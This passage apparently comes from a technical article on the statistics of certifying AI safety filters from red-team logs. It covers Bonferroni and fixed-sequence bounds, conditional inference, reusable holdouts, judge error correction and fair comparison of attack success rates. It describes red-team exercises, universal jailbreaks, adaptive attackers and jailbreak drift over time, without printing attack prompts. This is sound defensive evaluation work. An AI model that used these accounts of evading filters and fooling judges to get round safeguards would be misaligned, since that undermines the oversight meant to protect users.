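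Comparing margins alone makes Bonferroni look slightly worse than it is, because the method adds its margin to the winner's observed rate, which tends to be lower than its true rate. With one 4% filter and nine 5% filters, the Bonferroni bound averages about 5.0%, compared with about 5.6% after an even split. The comparison in the table is accurate when one filter is far better than the rest, because luck then has little effect on which filter wins.

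Bonferroni does better still when failures are rare. If a filter has no failures in n attempts, its Bonferroni bound is approximately ln(k/0.05)/n, where k is the number of candidates. With an even split, the bound from a test half with no failures is approximately ln(20)/(n/2). The two bounds are equal at 20 candidates, and Bonferroni's is tighter with fewer. If ten filters each block all 520 prompts, the Bonferroni bound is 1.01%, while an even split gives 1.15%.

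So for a short list of fixed candidates, a developer who needs only an upper bound will often do better without a split. But the observed failure rate beside the bound is still too low on average, and the bound has only unconditional coverage, so it fails too often in the cases where the developer chose the wrong filter.

### Certifying filter thresholds

Often the candidates are settings of one filter. A classifier gives each input a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the filter blocks. A high threshold annoys fewer legitimate users but lets more attacks through. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat this as a problem of testing many hypotheses:

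1. List the thresholds and set a limit on the failure rate, such as 5%.
2. For each threshold, test the hypothesis that its failure rate is above the limit.
3. Certify the thresholds for which the test rejects this hypothesis, using a method that keeps the chance of any false certification below 5%.
4. Choose freely among the certified thresholds.

The method is attractive because its last step can reuse the same data. All the certified thresholds meet the limit at once with 95% probability, so the developer can choose the one that performs best on some other measure.

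Bonferroni works in the third step, but fixed-sequence testing takes advantage of the thresholds' natural order. The developer starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full 5% level, and stops at the first that fails. This needs no correction for the number of thresholds, because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

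Suppose a developer tests nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, on the same 2,000 attacks, and the first six let through 18, 31, 47, 66, 80 and 97 attacks. With a 5% limit on the failure rate, a test at the 5% level certifies a threshold that lets through at most 83 attacks. Testing the thresholds in order therefore certifies those up to 0.5 and stops at 0.6. A Bonferroni correction for nine thresholds would lower the maximum to 75 attacks and certify only the thresholds up to 0.4.

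The developer must fix the order without looking at these data. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the failure rate doesn't rise steadily with the threshold. An irregular pattern can only make the sequence stop too early. Unrelated filters have no natural order, but Angelopoulos and colleagues describe learning one from a separate part of the data. A developer could rank the filters on the selection set and then test them in that order on the test set.

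Another method, conformal risk control, limits the failure rate only on average over repetitions of the calibration test. For yes-or-no outcomes, it picks the highest threshold at which (x + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the limit. With a 5% limit, it would accept 99 successes in 2,000 attempts, while the method above accepts 83. The chosen threshold's true failure rate could still be above 5% in nearly half of all repetitions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee and finds that the stronger one leads to more conservative thresholds and typically needs more data. A safety report should therefore state which guarantee it uses.

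*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bonferroni version to safety filters made from a general-purpose language model. These filters have no threshold to adjust, so the developer can change them only by rewriting their instructions. The procedure writes a fixed pool of instructions using training data, then computes a Bonferroni bound on each one's missed-attack rate from separate data. Among the instructions whose bound meets the target, it picks the one that lets the most harmless requests through. On held-out tests from four datasets, covering prompt injection and two kinds of information leak, the chosen instructions' missed-attack rates stayed within the target.

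The procedure's guarantee about harmless requests is much looser. With ten candidates and 2,000 harmless requests, it ensures with 95% confidence only that the chosen filter's pass rate is within about 7.7 percentage points of the best certified candidate's.

### Conditioning on the choice, and data carving

Bonferroni protects against every possible winner, while conditional inference corrects only for the filter that actually won. The developer calculates how surprising that filter's count is among repetitions in which it wins. Suppose the winner let through 85 of 2,000 attacks and the runner-up let through 90. Given the runner-up's count, the winner's count must have been below 90 for it to win. If the counts are independent and normally distributed, the winner's count follows a normal distribution cut off at 90, and the developer can use that distribution to calculate the bound on its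 failure rate.

The table gives the 95% upper bound for different runner-up counts, with the standard deviation held at 9.7:

| Successes of the runner-up | Conditional upper bound |
|---|---|
| 88 | 9.0% |
| 90 | 7.1% |
| 95 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 5.4% |
| 110 | 5.1% |

If the runner-up is far behind, the bound is almost the same as the ordinary one, which is also 5.1%. If the runner-up is close, the bound is much higher than the 5.5% that Bonferroni would give for ten filters. The method also requires a precise description of how the developer chose the filter. *Inference conditional on selection* points out that unrecorded, ad hoc exploration of the data can't meet this requirement, and that each new selection rule needs its own derivation.

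Data carving combines this idea with a split. The developer chooses the filter using only the selection set, then estimates its failure rate from all the data, conditional on the choice. This uses information that an ordinary split discards. For example, if one filter beats the others by a wide margin in the selection set, its count there is hardly biased and would improve the estimate. Carving always keeps at least the test set's share of the information, so it doesn't produce the enormous intervals in the table when filters perform similarly. The review reports a proof that carving is strictly more powerful than sample splitting. However, the conditional distribution can be hard to calculate, and software for carving is not readily available.

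A simpler method gives a better point estimate. The developer splits the data once at random and deploys the filter that wins. The developer then redraws the split several thousand times, keeps only the draws in which the same filter wins, and averages its test failure rate over them. In each of these draws the test data are independent of the choice, so the average is still unbiased for the deployed filter, and it is less noisy than the rate from one split. If the filter wins under every split, the estimate is its failure rate on the full data. This differs from trying splits until one gives a favorable result, because the first draw alone determines the filter and the developer does not choose which later draws count.

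The averaging step doesn't give an interval. To get one, the developer needs randomized conditional inference, which means choosing a filter using a noisy version of the data, then computing the interval from all the data, conditional on that choice. *Inference conditional on selection* tested a version of this method on 1,000 simulated datasets per setting, dividing 200 observations into groups and estimating each group's average. For the same quality of grouping, the method's intervals were narrower than those from splitting or thinning, and they narrowed further as the groups became easier to tell apart.

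### A holdout for repeated tuning

The methods so far work poorly when a developer tunes a filter over many rounds. Each new version depends on the results of the last one, so there is no fixed list of candidates, and a new test set for every round would soon use up the data. A reusable holdout limits what the developer learns from the test data in each round, so the same data can be used for many rounds.

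Jawad and colleagues use a version called Guess-and-Check. For each new set of instructions, it works as follows:

1. Calculate an upper bound on the missed-attack rate from the training data. If it exceeds the limit, reject the candidate without consulting the holdout.
2. Otherwise, calculate the bound from the holdout. If the training bound is higher, release the training bound, which reveals only that the check succeeded.
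3. If the training bound is not higher, release a rounded version of the holdout result and record a failure.

Each check uses up part of the total 5% allowance for error, and failures use it up faster. The search has to stop when the remaining allowance is too small to support a useful rounded answer.

The protection makes the bound less precise. Under the paper's formula, the tenth check has an error allowance of about 0.02% even if all the earlier checks succeeded. The holdout bound then needs a margin of about 3.6 standard errors, compared with 2.6 for Bonferroni bounds on ten candidates fixed in advance. Jawad and colleagues found the adaptive search most useful when none of the instructions in a fixed pool met the limit while letting enough harmless requests through. The guarantee no longer holds if a developer reads the holdout attacks that got through and edits the filter to block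 them.

A simpler option is to tune on the selection set without restriction and use the test set only once, at the end. The developer can then explore in any way, including steps that nobody recorded. But if the final filter fails the test, the developer has no clean data left for the next version.

### When the claim covers the worst attack family

All the methods above produce a rate or bound for whatever the developer chose. A claim that no attack family in the log succeeds more than a certain share of the time is different, because the family the developer chooses to test again may not be the worst one. This claim doesn't require choosing a family, so there is no reason to split the data.

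Consider one filter, fixed in advance. The developer calculates an ordinary 95% upper bound for every family and reports the highest. Let w be the family with the highest true rate, p_w, and let U_w be its bound. The reported figure is at least U_w, so

P(p_w ≤ highest bound) ≥ P(p_w ≤ U_w) ≥ 0.95

The truly worst family doesn't depend on the data, so only that family's bound has to hold, and the developer doesn't have to know which family it is. Bonferroni bounds for all the families are also valid, but they are higher than this claim requires. They are necessary if the developer publishes a bound for each family and wants all of them to hold at once.

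In the earlier example of ten families with 200 attempts each and a true rate of 5%, the highest count of successes averages about 15. The ordinary upper bound for 15 in 200 is about 11.3%, and the Bonferroni bound is 13.7%. If the developer put half of each family's attempts in a selection set, the highest count among the test halves would be about 8 in 100, which gives a bound of about 14%.

The highest bound may come from a family with few attempts instead of one with many successes. A family with 20 attempts and no successes has an upper bound of 13.9%, so it would set the reported figure in this example. The developer can lower that figure only by collecting more attempts from that family, so how attempts are divided among families matters more than the total.

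If the developer also chooses among ten filters, it needs to correct for the number of filters but still not for the number of families. Without a split, it calculates each family's bound at the 99.5% level, takes the highest bound for each filter, and can then deploy any of them. The chance that at least one of the ten figures is too low is at most 10 × 0.5%, or 5%. With a split, it chooses the filter on the selection set and reports the highest ordinary bound across the families in the test set. Angelopoulos and colleagues' framework also handles several risks at once, so a developer can require every family to stay below its own limit before certifying a threshold.

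## What a valid split does not guarantee

The selection set and the test set come from the same log, so a valid split removes selection bias but no other error. If the attacks are out of date or the judge that scored them makes mistakes, both sets share the problem, and the failure rates measured on them can agree closely while both are wrong.

### Old attacks and a new filter

Replaying a log tests a filter on attacks written against one system by people who have not tried to defeat that filter. The test rate is a sound estimate of how often those old attacks get past the filter, but future attackers will see which of their attempts it blocks and change their approach. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) both report that defences with very low reported attack success rates have failed once attackers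 adapted to them.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found in two attack families that changing the template or other settings made attacks succeed on prompts where the best single configuration had failed. A filter that blocks the logged version of an attack may therefore let through a variant of the same technique.

Replay can also make comparisons between filters unfair. Suppose the developer collected its log while an old filter was running, and 100 of the 2,000 attacks got past it. On replay, only 40 get past a new filter. The new filter may be better, but the attackers also spent the whole exercise looking for weaknesses in the old one. If they had targeted the new filter instead, the old one might have had the same advantage on replay. Splitting the log doesn't help, because the attacks in both sets are aimed at the old filter. It's fairer to compare the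 two on attacks that people wrote against the unfiltered model.

### A fresh exercise against the chosen filter

In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, red-teamers attack safeguards similar to the ones the developer will deploy. Experts first write a set of harmful requests. The red-teamers then try to get these answered, in any order and with any wording, and can use anything a real misuser could get, including jailbreaks from the internet. The developer pays the red-teamers for succeeding and makes sure they have no stake in the release. It also doesn't train the safeguards on their queries, except through the routine patching that would happen in deployment, to avoid overfitting to this team.

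The result is a curve for each red-teamer relating time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. Time is more informative than a failure rate when an attacker can reuse a successful attack. An attacker who fails 999 times and then finds a universal jailbreak, which works for almost any request, has an attack success rate of 0.1%, but their next hundred requests may all succeed. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by patching the safeguards after every few fulfilled requests, because otherwise a red-teamer could fulfil the whole set with a single jailbreak.

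Testing continues after release, because many more people can then look for jailbreaks and share them. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the developer's threshold, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access, a figure Clymer and colleagues admit is arbitrary. They also call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The model assumes that misuse attempts are independent, which would be false if a jailbreak were widely shared.

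A developer who plans a fresh exercise can use the whole old log to choose the filter, because the new attacks will serve as the test set. In the earlier example with one 4% filter and nine 5% filters, using the whole log raises the chance of choosing the best filter from 52% with an even split to roughly 70%. Splitting the old log, or thinning its totals, is still useful in two ways.

If the chosen filter's failure rate on the test set is already above the developer's limit, there is little point in paying a red team to attack it, because new attackers can reuse the old attacks and add their own.

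The second is to measure adaptation. Suppose the developer reports 4.25% for the winning filter using the full counts, and a fresh red team then succeeds in 5% of its attempts. The winner's curse alone would produce this rise, which could be mistaken for adaptation by the attackers. The test set's rate averages 5%, so comparing the fresh result with it would correctly show no change.

If the red team attacks two or three finalists and the developer deploys the one with the fewest successful attacks, the winner's curse applies to the new data too. The developer then has to split that data as well, or publish bounds that hold for all the finalists at once.

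### Attackers who learn

The clustering models assume that each attacker's success rate is constant, so they leave out learning.

Suppose all 40 attackers in the running example are equally skilled. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success until the attacker's first success, and a 20% chance after that. Over 50 attempts, attackers average 2.5 successes each, or 5%, as before. But the variance of their counts is about 14.5, six times the binomial value, and the usual formula would give an intra-attacker correlation of about 0.10. This extra variance comes from chance differences in when each attacker first succeeds, but a developer would attribute it to differences in skill.

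When attackers learn during the exercise, an attempt-level split is invalid even for a claim about these 40 attackers. If the same 40 people repeated the exercise from scratch, the successes in two random halves of each person's attempts would have a correlation of about 0.74. An attacker-level split is still valid as long as the attackers don't share their tricks, because everything one person learns stays in one set.

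Even then, the rate applies only to attackers who make about 50 attempts. If the same people made 200 attempts each, they would succeed 11.8% of the time on average. A report should therefore state how many attempts each attacker made, and preferably also the share of attackers who succeeded at least once. In this example, that share is about 40% after 50 attempts.

### Splitting by time

A developer can check for learning by comparing each attacker's first 25 attempts with their last 25. If each attacker's rate is constant, the two halves have the same expected rate, however much attackers differ. In the example, the first halves average 3.1% and the last halves 6.9%. With 40 attackers, the gap is nearly three standard errors, so the check would usually detect learning this strong. A random split would not reveal it, because both sets would have an expected rate of 5%.

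The order of attempts also helps separate learning from skill. People who have succeeded once tend to be more skilled, so their later success rate is above average even if nobody learns. In the beta-binomial model with an average rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.05, someone whose first success comes on the tenth attempt has an expected success rate of about 6.7% afterwards. A jump to 20% is far too large to be explained by differences in skill alone.

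Splitting the whole log at a calendar date instead checks whether attackers as a group have changed their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and ran it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. When they retrained the detector every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.1% of harmless requests.

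Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it, so ordinary changes in popular jailbreaks were enough to make the detector worse. They simulated part of the timeline by sampling some jailbreaks for each day according to their votes on a website at the time. A filter chosen from ten candidates is less closely fitted to old data than a detector trained on that data, so its failure rate may rise more slowly.

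A calendar split is useful as an additional check, but it cannot replace splitting by attacker. The same people can be active before and after the date, which leaves the two sets dependent. The later failure rate may also be higher only because weaker attackers gave up. The developer can combine the two methods by choosing the filter on early attempts from one group of attackers and testing it on late attempts from another. This discards about half of the log, and the late attacks are still attacks on the original system.

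### Errors in the verdicts

Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes that it records as successes, and f its false-positive rate, the share of real failures that it records as successes. If the true failure rate of the filter is p, then

observed rate = ps + (1 − p)f

When p is small, nearly all attempts are real failures, so the second term can be much larger than the first.

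*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that process audio, provides realistic values for s and f. Human annotators labeled 186 of 500 responses unsafe, and the automatic judge caught 183 of them (s = 98.4%). It also flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses (f = 13.7%). Those 43 all began with a clear refusal, then gave harmless information on the same subject.

Suppose the developer uses this judge on a filter with a true failure rate of 1%, with 1,000 attempts in each set. On average, each set contains 10 successful attacks and 990 failed ones. The judge labels nearly all of the 10 as successes, but also about 136 of the 990. The observed failure rate is therefore about 14.5% in both the selection and test sets. The rates agree because the same judge scored both sets, so their agreement does not show that either rate is accurate.

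The judge's errors also make it harder to choose the better filter. If one filter fails 1% of the time and another 2%, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 1,000 selection attempts, the developer picks the better one about 97% of the time with perfect verdicts and about 70% of the time with this judge.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the formula for p:

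p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

This correction dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Lee and colleagues estimate s and f from responses that people have also labeled, and their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those estimates. In the example, the corrected rate averages about 1%, but its standard error is about 2.6 percentage points if s and f are estimated from 500 labeled responses. With perfect verdicts, the standard error would be 0.3 points. Most of the extra error comes from uncertainty in f.

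At low failure rates it's better to have people read every recorded success in the test set, here about 145 responses. This removes the false positives, and the only remaining error is the 1.6% of real successes that the judge missed. The correction can be large. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had scored as harmful, and they agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% next to that number, apparently because two percentages were swapped.) Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average, though the test was hard because the sample left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right.

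Reading the recorded successes doesn't help if the judge misses most of the real ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught only about 18% to 22% of the defect patterns in a deployed agent's conversations. A rate of zero from such a judge sets no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labeled some of the data. If the developer knows that the judge catches a fraction s = 20% of real successes, the rule of three bounds ps, where p is the true failure rate. After no recorded successes in 1,000 independent attempts, the bound on p is 0.3% divided by 0.2, or 1.5%.

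A developer testing a filter against a release limit can adjust the limit instead of the observed rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) replaces a limit α with f + (s − f)α. For the audio judge, a 5% limit on the true failure rate becomes a 17.9% limit on the observed rate. A developer who compared observed rates with 5% would reject every filter, including a perfect one.

### Judges that treat filters differently

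If s and f are the same for every filter, judge errors shrink the differences between filters but don't change their order on average. In practice, s and f may differ between filters.

Two hypothetical filters each let through 10 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts. The first also lets through 400 harmless answers of a kind that confuses the audio judge, in which the model refuses and then explains. The second lets through only 100 of these. If the judge wrongly flags 13.7% of such answers and makes no mistakes on blocked attempts, the observed failure rates are about 6.5% and 2.4%. The developer will choose the second filter only because it blocks more harmless answers, and the test set will seem to confirm that it is safer.

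Correcting both filters with one set of error rates can make this worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem using language models' answers to exam questions. The correction divides by J = s − f, so a mismatch in the error rates has a larger effect when J is small. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order, with apparently high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, which for a red-team log means labeling a sample of responses for every filter.

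A judge's errors can also vary with the kind of attack. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran two widely used judges on about 5.3 million responses, and the two judges' measured attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. False positives most inflate the success rates of attacks that make many tries and count the best result. With f = 1%, an attack that never works has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success in 100 independent tries. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defence. This would expose a judge like the one in the audio study, but it could miss a false-positive rate of 1%, which would produce only about one error in 100 harmless responses. If the true failure rate were also 1%, those false positives would double the observed rate.

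### Comparing rates from different attack sets

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison still wouldn't be meaningful. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate is a valid estimate of the underlying quantity.

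Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%, failed the first condition. For the first method, a prompt counted as broken if the best of 392 responses succeeded, while the second method had only one response per prompt. When the researchers sent a different set of harmful prompts to a model without any jailbreak and took 50 responses to each, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts.

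To illustrate the second condition, they describe two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. A judge labels 80% of the responses from each system correctly, yet the observed success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of real successes against the first system and 90% against the second, and wrongly counts 16% and 30% of failed attacks as successes. So equal judge accuracy is not enough to make the observed rates comparable.

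The same conditions apply to filters. Suppose two filters are identical, and each lets through 1% of role-play attacks and 10% of encoded ones. One developer tests its filter on 800 role-play attacks and 200 encoded ones, and another uses 200 and 800:

| | Role play | Encoded text | Pooled failure rate | Average of the two families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 8 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 2.8% | 5.5% |
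| Second filter | 2 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 8.2% | 5.5% |

Each developer can split its own log correctly and get an unbiased test rate, but the pooled rates still differ by a factor of three. Giving attack families the same weights in both logs removes the difference here because attacks within each family are equally strong in both. If one log's role-play attacks came from experts and the other's from beginners, reweighting would not be enough.

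It is more reliable to run both filters on the same attacks, with the same number of tries per request, and to measure judge errors separately for each filter. The attackers' knowledge also has to match. If one filter's failure rate comes from people trying to beat it and the other's comes from replaying old attacks, the two rates estimate different quantities, even if both filters face identical text.
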